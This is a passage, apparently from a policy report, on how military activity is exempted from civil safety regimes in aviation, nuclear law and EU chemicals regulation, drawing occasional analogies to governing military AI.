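The military's exemption from the FAA's rules on safety management systems mattered more than its better-known exemption for broadcasting. ICAO requires states to make airlines and air traffic services run such a system, a formal process for finding hazards before they cause accidents. The NTSB listed the Army's lack of a fully working system among the factors that contributed to the collision. Between January 2018 and February 2025, radar data showed 348 encounters in which a helicopter on the two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of a fixed-wing aircraft. In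 the year before the collision, the brigade's safety manager received five near-miss reports from the battalion. Three were about wildlife, one was about drive-shaft covers left open, and one was about an off-duty event.

The Army's own rules should have helped. A Defense Department instruction required programmes for monitoring flight data, protecting pilots who report errors, and observing crews at work. The brigade had none of these programmes and could not tell when its helicopters flew too high. An Army inspection in November 2024 still rated the battalion's safety management 94% compliant.

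The civil rules might not have prevented the collision. The airline had an approved safety management system, and the FAA's air traffic organization had its own system and most of the data, but neither identified the danger. Still, the exclusion helped isolate the Army, which took no part in the programme through which airlines and the FAA pool safety information and did not ask the FAA for data.

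### What has changed since the collision

The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Those most relevant to the military's exemption went to the Army and the aviation policy board of the Department of War (called the Defense Department until September 2025). The NTSB recommended that the services let crews switch on their ADS-B Out broadcasts in flight and check at least once a year that transponders transmit correctly. It also recommended that the Army monitor flight data from its helicopters, and that military aircraft carry ADS-B In, with audible alerts, wherever the FAA requires ADS-B Out. These changes would preserve the exemption for sensitive missions while making it easier to limit it to flights that need secrecy.

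The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport immediately after the accident, and in March 2025 it removed the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts. It also reduced the rate of arrivals. The Army ordered a one-time inspection of transponders, but by January 2026 it still had no recurring check. In August 2025 it told pilots of Black Hawks with a certain external fitting to stay 50 feet below any maximum altitude. The Army did not release its own investigation until October 2026. The investigation found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

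Congress has found it harder to agree on rules for the military than on rules for civilians. The annual defence act signed in December 2025 barred military helicopters from training near Washington unless they gave warning in a form that airliners' existing collision-avoidance systems could detect, though it allowed waivers. The Army's helicopter would have met this requirement on the night of the accident, since its transponder set off the airliner's warning. The House and the Senate also passed competing safety bills, and the investigators urged them to reconcile the two, according to Ryan's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (2026).

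On 17 November 2026 the leaders of the two transport committees agreed in principle that aircraft with ADS-B Out must also carry ADS-B In, as Walsh reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026). The agreement covers civil aviation. The military provisions were still under negotiation, in talks that also involve the armed services committees. Funk reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, one of the negotiators, said military aircraft in shared airspace "must meet the same standards as everyone else". The main airline pilots' union wants military aircraft to use both ADS-B Out and ADS-B In, under rules the FAA would set and oversee. That oversight may matter as much as the equipment, because it could stop a military unit from deciding for itself that a flying test is a sensitive mission.

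### Military airworthiness rules copied from civil ones

Air forces also adopt civil standards when no treaty requires it. The main European example is the European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs), which national military authorities have developed together through the European Defence Agency since 2008. Airworthiness means an aircraft's fitness to fly safely, and the rules for it cover design, production and maintenance. The EMARs closely follow the EU's civil rules and use matching numbers. EMAR 21, on certifying aircraft and their parts, corresponds to the civil Part 21, and EMAR 145, on maintenance organizations, to Part 145.

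Money and convenience explain much of this. The same companies often build and repair both airliners and military transports, and if the rules match, a firm with a civil approval needs less extra work to get a military one. Several European countries also fly the same aircraft, such as the Airbus A400M transport, and common rules make it easier for one country to accept maintenance done in another.

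Accidents have pushed in the same direction. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the work meant to show the aircraft was safe had been done badly, and called for an independent military regulator. Britain set up its Military Aviation Authority the following year and later based much of its airworthiness regulation on the EMARs, as Australia has done since 2016.

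The EMARs have no legal force until a state writes them into its own military regulations, and the state may alter them in the process. They mainly cover aircraft and the organizations that design and maintain them, and much less where and how crews fly. Rules of this kind might have caught the Black Hawk's transponder settings, and perhaps the altimeter errors, but they would not have moved the helicopter route. Defence ministries can also accept a higher risk when an operation requires it, which a civil regulator would rarely allow an airline to do.

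Military authorities have a partial substitute for ICAO's audits. Before one authority relies on another's certificates, it can examine how the other works, using a common set of questions, and then formally recognize it. An authority that fails may lose the chance to share maintenance and spare parts. This is a smaller penalty than losing access to the American airline market, but it still matters to a defence ministry. The examiners are usually allies with whom the ministry already shares some secrets, and rival air forces don't have these reasons to let each other in.

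### When a residual duty works

Exempt operators are most likely to honor a residual duty when breaching it would also harm them. A warship that ignores the right-of-way rules may be sunk, and an air force that neglects maintenance loses crews. This motive is almost absent under the pollution treaties, since dumped plastic floats away from the ship, and Congress had to set deadlines for the US Navy. Air forces have some such motive in shared airspace, because a reconnaissance crew would also die in a collision with an airliner, but collisions are so rare that the everyday advantage of staying hidden can easily seem more important.

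The collision near Washington shows that self-interest is not enough. The Army had every reason to avoid it, but did not know how often helicopters and airliners were coming close to each other. Breaches have to be visible to somebody who can correct them, and the evidence was in databases that the Army did not use and the FAA did not properly examine. Merely passing on such information can help. The NTSB found that one helicopter operator near the airport changed its procedures when it learned that its aircraft had been setting off airliners' collision warnings. That change required no new powers. A radar track gives outsiders evidence of a breach, but such evidence would often be missing for a residual duty on military AI.

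The wording matters most when a state and its critics disagree about a particular act. A legislature or newspaper can check the act against a duty to follow the civil standard so far as practicable, but under a duty of "due regard" the two sides are likely to argue about what the phrase means. Either duty is weak if the operator alone decides what is practicable or which missions are sensitive. The collision regulations at sea avoid much of this problem because they apply to warships from the start and permit only limited departures, for stated reasons.

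## Military reactors and materials in nuclear law

Nuclear treaties exclude whole military facilities and stocks of material. These change status much less often than aircraft, whose status under the Chicago Convention can change from one flight to the next. Each government decides which of its own reactors and plutonium are military, and no international body reviews that decision under the safety treaties.

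The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, does the administrative work for most of these treaties. Some aim to prevent accidents, and others theft or sabotage. The IAEA also runs "safeguards", a system of accounting and inspection that checks whether a state is diverting civil uranium or plutonium into weapons. Safeguards do not assess safety, so a reactor can be safe without being under safeguards, or the reverse.

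### The convention on power-plant safety

Governments negotiated the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. It covers "any land-based civil nuclear power plant" and the fuel and waste facilities on the same site that directly serve the plant. It therefore excludes submarine reactors and the reactors that make plutonium for weapons. It also excludes many civil facilities, such as research reactors, enrichment plants and, because of the words "land-based", Russia's floating power station in the Arctic.

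The Convention on Nuclear Safety imposes broad duties and few detailed standards. A state must license and inspect its plants, assess their safety before construction and throughout their lives, and prepare for emergencies. Article 8 requires an effective separation between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. A navy that regulates its own reactors could not meet this requirement, so extending the convention to military reactors would change who supervises them as well as the rules that apply to them.

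The treaty does not define "civil", and a plant can be civil as a facility but partly military in purpose. At the Watts Bar power station in Tennessee, a government-owned utility generates electricity for the public and also irradiates special rods to produce tritium, a gas used in American nuclear warheads. The civil regulator licenses the plant for both jobs, so people living nearby have the same protection whatever it produces.

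Under a plan it agreed with the United States in 2006, India opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to IAEA safeguards and kept the other eight closed, although those eight also supply the grid. The plan concerned inspection rather than safety, but it shows how much freedom a government has when it classifies its own facilities.

The convention relies on peer review, which the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* (2024) describes. Each government submits a report on its own nuclear programme, due seven and a half months before a review meeting that is normally held every three years. Other governments can post questions until four months before the meeting, and the answers are due a month before it. At the meeting, officials present the report to a group of countries, which discusses good practices and remaining problems. The debates are confidential, but since 2017 the IAEA has published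 the national reports within 90 days of the meeting unless the government concerned objects.

Nobody inspects plants as part of this process, and the convention has no verification provisions, as NTI, an American non-profit that tracks nuclear treaties, notes. Reviewers can press a government on its report, but they depend heavily on what it chooses to disclose. The parties have also been reluctant to tighten the rules for civil plants. In 2015 they considered a Swiss proposal to amend the convention's provisions on design and construction, but adopted a declaration with guidelines instead.

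When India signed the convention, it declared that military nuclear power plants should be covered too, probably because radioactive fallout does the same harm whether the reactor is civil or military, and because India has long objected to nuclear rules that constrain civil programmes but exempt the established nuclear powers' military facilities. The declaration did not change the treaty, which India ratified anyway in 2005.

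India had the stronger argument on safety. Secrecy is a strong reason to keep foreign inspectors off a submarine, but a much weaker reason to refuse a peer review in which each government writes its own report. A defence ministry could describe its regulator, training and emergency plans without revealing a reactor's design. It would still have to answer awkward questions from other governments, which may be what the nuclear powers wanted to avoid.

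### Waste, theft and accidents

The 1997 convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste also excludes military programmes, with two exceptions. It covers military waste once a government permanently transfers it to an exclusively civilian programme, or earlier if the government declares the waste to be covered. Under the preamble, states should manage excluded military waste in line with the convention's objectives, but no article obliges them to. The arrangement suits defence ministries, which usually want to hand over their waste eventually. Its weakness is that the waste may sit in military tanks for decades before the transfer and can leak during that time.

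The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material deals with theft. It originally covered mainly civil material in international transport, and an amendment in force since 2016 extended it to civil facilities and to domestic storage and use. The amended text excludes material that a state uses or retains for military purposes and any facility containing such material, so one military stock can exempt a whole storage site. By most estimates, more than four-fifths of the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium is in military or other non-civilian programmes, so the convention does not cover most of the material that could be used in a bomb.

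The 1986 convention on early notification of accidents covers more military activity. Governments wrote it within five months of Chernobyl, after the Soviet Union had at first kept silent about the accident. A state must notify others of an accident at any nuclear reactor, wherever it is, including on a submarine, if a release may cross a border and affect safety in another country. Accidents with nuclear weapons fall under a separate article, which says only that states "may" give notice. The five recognized nuclear powers announced in 1986 that they would do so voluntarily.

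| Treaty | What it excludes | How military activity can still come under it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety (1994) | Everything except land-based civil power plants | No route |
| Spent fuel and waste (1997) | Waste within military programmes | Permanent transfer to a civilian programme, or a declaration |
| Physical protection (1980, amended 2005) | Military material and any facility containing it | No route while the material stays military |
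| Early notification (1986) | Weapons accidents, which carry no duty to notify | Military reactors are covered; notice of weapons accidents is voluntary |

The condition that a release must threaten another country leaves a gap. In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons test on the White Sea killed at least five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in the city of Severodvinsk. American officials linked the explosion to a nuclear-powered missile. Russia's state nuclear corporation took two days to acknowledge that radioactive material was involved. Even if the device contained a reactor, Russia could argue that the release was too small to matter abroad, and other governments had little evidence to dispute this.

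### The Euratom rulings

The Euratom Treaty of 1957, which governs nuclear energy in what is now the European Union, has no general clause on military activity. The European Commission twice sued Britain in the EU's Court of Justice, arguing that the treaty's health rules applied to military reactors, and lost both cases.

The first case, C-61/03, concerned Jason, a small reactor that the Royal Navy used for training at its college in Greenwich, London. Article 37 of the treaty requires a member state to send the Commission data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste, so that the Commission can judge whether the plan might contaminate another member state. Britain dismantled Jason in the late 1990s and refused to supply the data because the reactor was military. The Commission argued that the treaty protected people from radiation whatever its source. It added that the drafters had expressly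 excluded defence material from the treaty's inspection rules, and would have done the same elsewhere if they had wanted to.

In April 2005 the Court ruled for Britain, finding that the treaty's aims were essentially civil and commercial. It also drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of a general defence clause, reasoning that if the drafters had meant to cover military activity, they would have given states a way to protect their defence interests. The judges added that protecting health remained vital, and they left open the possibility of measures under the EU's other treaties.

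The second case, C-65/04, concerned the submarine HMS *Tireless*, which developed a leak in its reactor's cooling system in May 2000 and put into Gibraltar, where it stayed for a year while the Royal Navy repaired it. A Euratom directive required governments to tell people in advance how to protect themselves if a radiological emergency was likely to affect them. The Commission said that Britain had not done this for the people of Gibraltar. The Court dismissed the case in March 2006 because a directive based on the Euratom Treaty could not apply more broadly than the treaty itself.

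The Court's reading of the treaty is defensible, but it denied people near the *Tireless* a right they would have had near a civil reactor. Nearly 30,000 people lived beside the submarine, with Spain a short distance away, and Euratom law did not entitle them to advice on what to do in an emergency. Publishing that advice need not have revealed anything about the submarine.

### Taking uranium out of inspection for submarines

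Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, all members except the five recognized nuclear powers give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on nuclear material in peaceful activities. The treaty does not forbid them to fuel submarines with uranium. But inspectors can't easily track the fuel on board, because the fuel's design and the submarine's movements are secret.

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, deals with this in paragraph 14. The procedure is as follows:

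1. The state informs the IAEA of the activity. It must make clear that the use does not conflict with any promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make the material into a nuclear explosive while safeguards are suspended.
2. The state and the IAEA make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
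3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.
4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. It does not approve the military activity and has no right to classified knowledge of it. Paragraph 14 therefore resembles an exemption by permission, except that the IAEA can withhold its agreement only to get better terms, not because it objects to the military use.

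The quantities are large enough for those terms to matter. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235, when it is in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount with which a state could make a bomb. Outside estimates of the fuel in an American attack submarine run to several hundred kilograms. If a core held 500 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, the calculation would be:

500 kg × 0.93 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 18.6

One submarine would then carry enough uranium-235 for about 18 bombs.

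Paragraph 14 also depends on the physical fact that uranium used in a submarine is no longer in the civil stock, so inspectors can compare the amount that left with the amount that came back. Copying an AI model for military use leaves the civilian copy in place, so a similar system of accounts would not detect it.

No state has yet completed a paragraph 14 arrangement. Canada might have been the first, but it cancelled its plan for nuclear submarines in 1989. Australia and Brazil are now negotiating with the IAEA, and South Korea is likely to follow.

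Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with Britain and the United States. In June, the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, reported in *Agenda item 11* (2026) that talks were continuing on subjects such as how to treat the new facilities and the "material balance area", the unit within which inspectors account for nuclear material. The IAEA had visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples. On 10 September the three countries told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the arrangement would go to the Board once Australia and the IAEA's staff had agreed on it, according to FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026).

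The Australian Permanent Mission said in an earlier statement that Australia will receive its fuel in complete, welded power units. Turning the fuel into weapons would require chemical processing plants, which Australia does not have and has said it will not seek. Britain and the United States may not transfer any nuclear material for the submarines until the arrangement is in place. These conditions make secret diversion difficult, and Australia has strong reasons to keep its promises. But the fuel is still highly enriched uranium, the material inspectors most want to track.

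**Brazil.** Brazil is designing its own reactor and will make its own fuel. Its safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina, has a slightly different clause. This clause, Article 13, names submarine propulsion and provides for "special procedures". Brazil sent the IAEA a proposal in May 2022, and the IAEA responded that November with its own concept. By September 2024 inspectors were checking the design of a land-based prototype reactor, under a procedure the two sides had worked out to protect secrets, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). In May 2026 Brazil told the NPT's review conference that its regular consultations had brought progress, but did not announce an agreement.

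Brazil's submarine will use low-enriched uranium, which is much less useful for weapons than Australia's fuel. However, Brazil can enrich uranium and manufacture fuel, so the IAEA has more facilities to monitor. Brazil also regards the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, as voluntary, whereas Australia has one in force. An arrangement that is adequate for sealed imported fuel might therefore not be adequate for a country that makes its own.

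South Korea announced its own nuclear submarine project in May 2026 and plans to launch the first vessel in the mid-2030s. It has American consent to use uranium enriched to below 20%, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026).

Governments disagree about who should settle the terms. China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the Board's agenda, and the partners reply that safeguards talks are confidential between the IAEA and the state concerned. Mayhew explains in an analysis for the European Leadership Network that opponents have mainly asked for a special committee of the Board to negotiate a model arrangement. Brazil opposes a uniform approach because national programmes differ. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, argues that all three programmes exploit critical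 weaknesses in the NPT and its safeguards. He warned in InDepthNews in November 2025 that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements would set precedents for every later applicant.

The argument about precedent is stronger than the suspicion of Australia. If the IAEA accepts generous terms from a trusted state, it will struggle to demand stricter ones from a state it trusts less. A model arrangement would help, but a committee that included both China and the United States might never finish one. Publishing as much of each arrangement as secrecy allows would be more practical, and would let other governments see which terms depend on sealed fuel or on Australia's Additional Protocol. The AUKUS partners have promised only that the Board will receive the arrangement "for appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the Board could reject it.

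### Two records of self-regulation

Safeguards are concerned with weapons, while the safety of a submarine's reactor remains a national matter. Australia set up a dedicated naval nuclear regulator on 1 November 2025, according to the Australian Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Australia* (2026). It is separate from the navy but belongs to the defence minister's portfolio. A naval authority issues the licences for Brazil's nuclear-powered submarine, though the navy and the civil nuclear regulator formed a joint working group on licensing in August 2026, as O Tempo's *ANSN e Marinha criam grupo de trabalho para licenciamento de submarino nuclear* (2026) reported.

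The United States has regulated its own military nuclear work for about eighty years, with very different results in different programmes.

A single office, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the US Navy's reactors from design to disposal. It reports more than 7,500 reactor-years of operation and more than 170 million miles travelled without a reactor accident, and says nobody in the programme has received more than 2 rem of radiation in a year since 1980, against a federal limit of 5 rem for workers. These are mostly the office's own figures, but the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the programme's land sites for 14 months and told Congress in 1991 that it had found no significant deficiencies.

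The Navy's record has flaws. Two of its nuclear submarines sank, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, killing all 228 people on board. The Navy does not count either loss as a reactor accident, but *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down during the emergency, leaving the crew without the power to drive the submarine to the surface. In 2014 the Navy moved to expel at least 34 sailors from the nuclear programme for cheating on qualification tests at a training site. Even so, no civil operator has run as many reactors for as long with a better record, although naval reactors are much smaller than those in power stations.

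The plants that made America's nuclear weapons have a far worse record. The Atomic Energy Commission owned them and set their safety rules, and the Energy Department later took over both roles. At Hanford, in Washington State, the government made plutonium for more than four decades and left about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks. The department assumes that 67 of the tanks have leaked. In 2025 it estimated that finishing the clean-up would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. Every year since 2019 it has reported a total environmental liability above $500 billion, most of it from weapons work. It has finished cleaning up 92 of 107 sites, but the remaining 15 include the largest and most difficult.

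### Why the records differ

Part of the difference arises because a naval reactor keeps its fuel sealed inside metal, whereas producing plutonium requires dissolving used fuel in acid, which creates large volumes of liquid waste. The comparison also makes the Navy look somewhat better than it should, because the government reprocessed naval fuel at a site in Idaho until 1992, and that waste is now part of the Energy Department's clean-up.

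Other military reactors did much worse than the US Navy's, so the technology can't be the whole explanation. In January 1961 a small US Army reactor in Idaho exploded when an operator pulled its central control rod too far out by hand, killing all three men on duty. The Soviet navy had a series of serious accidents. Eight sailors died within weeks of a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961, and in 1985 a refuelling accident near Vladivostok caused an explosion that killed ten people. Soviet crews also lived beside their reactors, so personal danger was not enough to make the reactors safe.

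The organization of Naval Reactors probably matters more. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme for more than three decades, chose its officers himself and insisted on controlling every technical decision. Since he left in 1982, directors have normally served for eight years, much longer than most senior officers stay in one post. The director reports to both the Navy and the Energy Department, and a fleet commander who wants a submarine at sea cannot overrule the director on reactor safety. So although the office regulates itself, it is fairly independent of the people who would gain from skimping on safety.

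The Navy also needs other countries' consent to use their ports, and one bad accident could close many of those ports to its ships. Since 1964 the United States has given host governments standard assurances about the safety of its nuclear-powered warships, while refusing to let them inspect the reactors. In 1974 Congress made it easier for the government to pay people harmed by an accident with a warship's reactor. Host governments can refuse entry without seeing maintenance records, so the need for port access puts pressure on the Navy much as the need for access to the American market puts pressure on foreign airlines.

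Managers of the weapons plants had production targets to meet and no visitors to reassure about safety. The harm from a leaking tank took decades to appear, and secrecy kept people living nearby from finding out. In 1949, Hanford's operators deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding country in a secret experiment on detecting Soviet plutonium plants. The public did not learn of it until 1986.

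Conditions at the plants changed when outsiders gained some legal power over them, though the government never had to reveal how it built its warheads as a result. In 1984 a federal court rejected the Energy Department's claim that its weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was exempt from hazardous-waste law. Congress created an outside safety board in 1988 that could make recommendations but not enforce them. The FBI raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado in 1989, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. In 1992 Congress allowed states to fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous-waste law.

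Outside enforcement came too late to prevent most of the contamination, and it has worked slowly since. A 1989 agreement with Washington State and the Environmental Protection Agency set the Energy Department legally binding deadlines at Hanford, including one to begin turning tank waste into glass by 1999. The department renegotiated that deadline several times and began the work in October 2025.

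## Defence exemptions for regulated chemicals

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), applies to armed forces and arms makers unless a national authority grants them an exemption, whereas the nuclear treaties exclude military sites outright. REACH has been in force since 2007. It deals with ordinary industrial substances, such as those in paint, solder and explosives, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds armed forces directly.

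The EU's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) has been in force since 2007. It covers ordinary industrial substances, such as those in paint, solder and explosives, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds armed forces directly.

### What REACH requires of arms makers

A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. A supplier must tell its business customers if a product contains more than 0.1% by weight of a "substance of very high concern", such as one that causes cancer. The EU can also restrict a substance or put it on an authorisation list. Each substance on that list has a "sunset date", after which nobody may use it without an authorisation for that use.

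These rules are hard on arms makers because military equipment stays in service for decades and any new material needs long testing. The *Study on the Impact of REACH and CLP European Chemical Regulations* (2016), which the Finnish consultancy REACHLaw wrote for the European Defence Agency, gives the example of hexavalent chromium. It causes cancer but protects aluminium from corrosion, and the industry has struggled to replace it. Another example is lead, which stops tin solder from growing tiny metal whiskers. More than ten years of research had found nothing that did this as well.

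Article 2(3) of REACH originally let member states allow exemptions "in specific cases for certain substances" where necessary in the interests of defence. It left each government to decide who should approve exemptions, what evidence an applicant needed, how long an exemption could last and whether anyone had to publish it.

### How a company obtained an exemption

The European Defence Agency's *Germany* sets out the German procedure as it stood in November 2023:

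1. A contractor to the German armed forces applies in writing to their procurement office in Koblenz. It names the REACH duties from which it wants an exemption, such as registration or authorisation, and pays no fee.
2. The procurement office checks the file, adds a detailed statement on chemical safety and confirms that the exemption serves the interests of defence.
3. A second defence office, in Bonn, reviews the technical and legal case.
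4. The defence ministry decides. If it agrees, it sends the contractor a note that confirms the exemption for every German enforcement authority.

A German exemption normally covers a stated quantity of one substance for one defence project, and the contractor may not use any of that quantity elsewhere. A company could in principle ask for an exemption from all of REACH, but none had ever done so.

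Other countries have different rules. Romania's defence ministry limits exemptions to a year and can inspect the holder without notice, according to the European Defence Agency's *Romania*. Spain's defence ministry requires a report on the substance's health and environmental risks and its safe use throughout its life, and informs the health and environment ministries when it grants an exemption, according to the agency's *Spain*. In Belgium, the ministers of defence and the environment decide together, and the applicant pays €750, according to the agency's *Belgium*.

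| Country | Who decides | Usual duration | Treatment of other countries' exemptions | Exemptions granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Defence ministry | Tied to one project | Considers them, but makes its own assessment | 30 by November 2023 |
| Romania | Defence ministry | 1 year | Recognizes those held by visiting armed forces | 33 by July 2026, of which 7 were in force |
| Spain | Defence ministry | 3 years | Considers them, but makes its own assessment | 3 by July 2026, of which 1 was in force |
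| Belgium | Defence and environment ministers | 5 years | Does not recognize them | None by November 2023 |

### Why national practice varied

REACHLaw counted the exemptions that each country had granted by 2016. Greece had granted 63, Germany 15, Britain 10, Poland 6, Finland and Norway 3 each, and Cyprus 1. Nine countries had granted none, including France and Italy, which both have large arms industries. Another 12 had not reported a figure.

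These totals don't show which governments were lax. An exemption might cover a single notification duty or the whole regulation, and some countries exempted a product rather than a substance. Countries whose contractors imported more chemicals from outside the EU had more reason to grant exemptions from registration. REACHLaw also found that many governments had a policy of using exemptions from health and environmental law sparingly, so a country could have a complete exemption procedure and never use it.

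The differences mattered most for weapons that several countries build together, such as the Eurofighter combat aircraft. Most governments held that an exemption was valid only in the country that granted it, so a consortium might need one from each country where a supplier used the substance. One defence ministry disagreed, pointing out that the REACH restriction on dichloromethane, a solvent, lets states allow certain uses "on their territories", whereas Article 2(3) has no such words. On that reading, one country's exemption would be valid throughout the EU. Companies would have had much less paperwork, but the most lenient government could have decided for all the others.

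Governments were also unsure what counted as defence. REACHLaw describes a research organization that made kits of explosives for training sniffer dogs and supplied them to the armed forces and the police. One of the explosives, 2,4-DNT, had passed its sunset date in August 2015, and nobody had applied for an authorisation. A defence exemption could cover the kits supplied to the armed forces, but it was unclear whether it could also cover those supplied to the police.

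An exemption also can't force anyone to sell the substance. If REACH drives a chemical off the much larger civil market, its manufacturer may stop making it or raise the price sharply, even if the defence ministry has granted an exemption. Fabien Michelin, who works on REACH at the European Defence Agency, made this point in a talk in June 2025. *Challenges and perspectives for strengthening European military capabilities* (Michelin, 2025) calls the exemption "a limited and temporary solution" that does not keep a dual-use substance on the market. Civil rules therefore affect armed forces that rely on civil suppliers, even when those forces are exempt.

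### The European Defence Agency's code of conduct

The European Defence Agency, through which EU governments cooperate on military equipment, began work on the problem in 2009. It could not grant exemptions or overrule a ministry that did. According to one of its project pages, its members asked it in March 2010 to help them agree on common standards, and that October it opened a public website where each country could describe its exemption procedure.

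In March 2015 the members adopted a voluntary code of conduct. Under the code, a government should consider an exemption only as a last resort, after looking at whether the company could comply with REACH or switch to a safer substance. An annex sets minimum standards for applications, intended to provide the same level of safety as REACH. Governments also agreed to publish their procedures, and they may choose to find ways of recognizing one another's decisions. Every member except Poland signed up, as did Norway.

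REACHLaw reported that by November 2016, eight members and Norway had procedures that fully matched the code, and two more came close. Four were still writing or revising theirs, and 12 had not replied. The code had made application files more alike, but it did not cover who could apply, how long an exemption lasted or how a ministry reached its decision. Countries made little progress in recognising each other's exemptions, and as the table shows, Germany and Spain still make their own assessments.

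In REACHLaw's consultation, 73% of the defence ministries and 90% of the defence companies that responded favoured a simpler approach, excluding defence from REACH fully or partly. The companies said an exclusion would give them more time to find substitutes and would work across borders. But an exclusion might also have removed much of the pressure to look for substitutes, since 79% of the companies surveyed said REACH had led them to do more research and development.

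### What changed in 2026

The EU rewrote Article 2(3) in Regulation 2026/2382, dated 21 October 2026 and published on 3 November. It applied the same approach to the defence exemptions in its rules on labelling chemicals and on biocides, such as disinfectants and pesticides for non-farm use. The agreed wording appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026):

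| | Original text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Which situations | "in specific cases" | No limit |
| Which chemicals | "certain substances" | "substances" |
| On what ground | "where necessary in the interests of defence" | Unchanged |
| Who may grant it | Member states | Unchanged |

The old text required a government to identify a case and a substance, while the new one would let it exempt a whole class of activity if it considered this necessary for defence, for example by exempting all the chemicals used to make artillery shells. A national authority must still decide on the exemption, but a single decision that broad would work much like an exclusion.

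The European Commission proposed the change in June 2025, in a package meant to speed up European rearmament after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) argues that states had used the exemption too restrictively for industry to develop, produce and maintain equipment. It says governments interpreted the article narrowly because of the code of conduct and the limit to specific cases.

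The Commission had little evidence for this and relied mainly on complaints from governments and companies. It cited no evaluation of how the exemption had worked. It also carried out no impact assessment, saying that it had no time for one and that such a targeted change did not need one. The number of exemptions suggests the old wording left governments plenty of room to grant them. Greece granted 63 under the same text that France never used. Germany's total doubled between 2016 and 2023, and Romania went from none in 2016 to 33 a decade later, although some of Romania's may be renewals, since each lasts only a year. National policy probably limited the numbers more than the wording did. The Commission's argument about speed was stronger, because a company that has to triple its output of ammunition in a year can't easily apply for one substance and one project at a time.

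### What Parliament wanted and what survived

In December 2025, three committees of the European Parliament tried to make states grant exemptions only where these were "demonstrably necessary and proportionate", according to the Parliament's *Defence readiness and facilitating defence investments and conditions for defence industry*. The applicant would have had to show that the exemption was essential for maintaining a defence capability. Governments would have had to protect workers who handled the exempt substances and, where possible, monitor soil, water and air near military sites.

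The committees also dealt with factories that make civilian and military goods on the same production line. If a company could prove that separating the two was technically impossible, a state could have extended the exemption to everything the line produced. The extension would have excluded substances that cause cancer or harm reproduction, and the state would have had to review it regularly. An AI company that serves civilian and military customers with the same model would raise much the same problem.

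Almost none of this reached the articles of the regulation. The negotiators kept the Commission's wording for Article 2(3) and added a sentence to the preamble saying that states should allow exemptions "only where justified as necessary in the interests of defence". The preamble also refers to governments' responsibility to balance defence against a high level of protection for health and the environment. *Forsvarsberedskap og tilrettelegging av forsvarsinvesteringer knyttet til farlige stoffer (Omnibus V)* (2026), on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation, reproduces the preamble as adopted.

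A preamble can guide how a court reads a law, but it doesn't impose duties. EU courts generally expect a state to act proportionately when it departs from common rules, so a judge might still apply something like Parliament's test. But somebody would have to bring the case, and people who live near an exempt factory may never learn that it is exempt. Parliament's ban on exempting carcinogens disappeared, and so did the provision on shared production lines, which leaves each government to decide how far an exemption extends to civilian goods.

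Laëtitia Sédou, who works for a European network that opposes the arms trade, criticized the proposal before the final deal. In *L'Omnibus défense de la Commission européenne*, Sédou (2026) argues that the ground for exemption is so vague that a state could exempt almost any defence activity from the rules. Lawyers at Linklaters, who have no objection to rearmament, read the text similarly. They told clients in *Simplification of EU chemicals regulation* that states could exempt substances from virtually all EU chemicals requirements if they thought defence required it.

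The phrase that Sédou calls vague had been in REACH from the beginning, and for nearly twenty years most governments used it cautiously. The two limits that the EU removed had helped keep exemptions narrow, but so had national law. Germany's Chemicals Act, as the European Defence Agency quotes it, lets the defence ministry grant exemptions only in specific cases and for certain substances. Unless Germany amends that act, the ministry cannot use the wider freedom that REACH now gives it. Romania doesn't accept applications for exemption from the whole of REACH. The new text may therefore widen the national differences that the code of conduct was meant to reduce.

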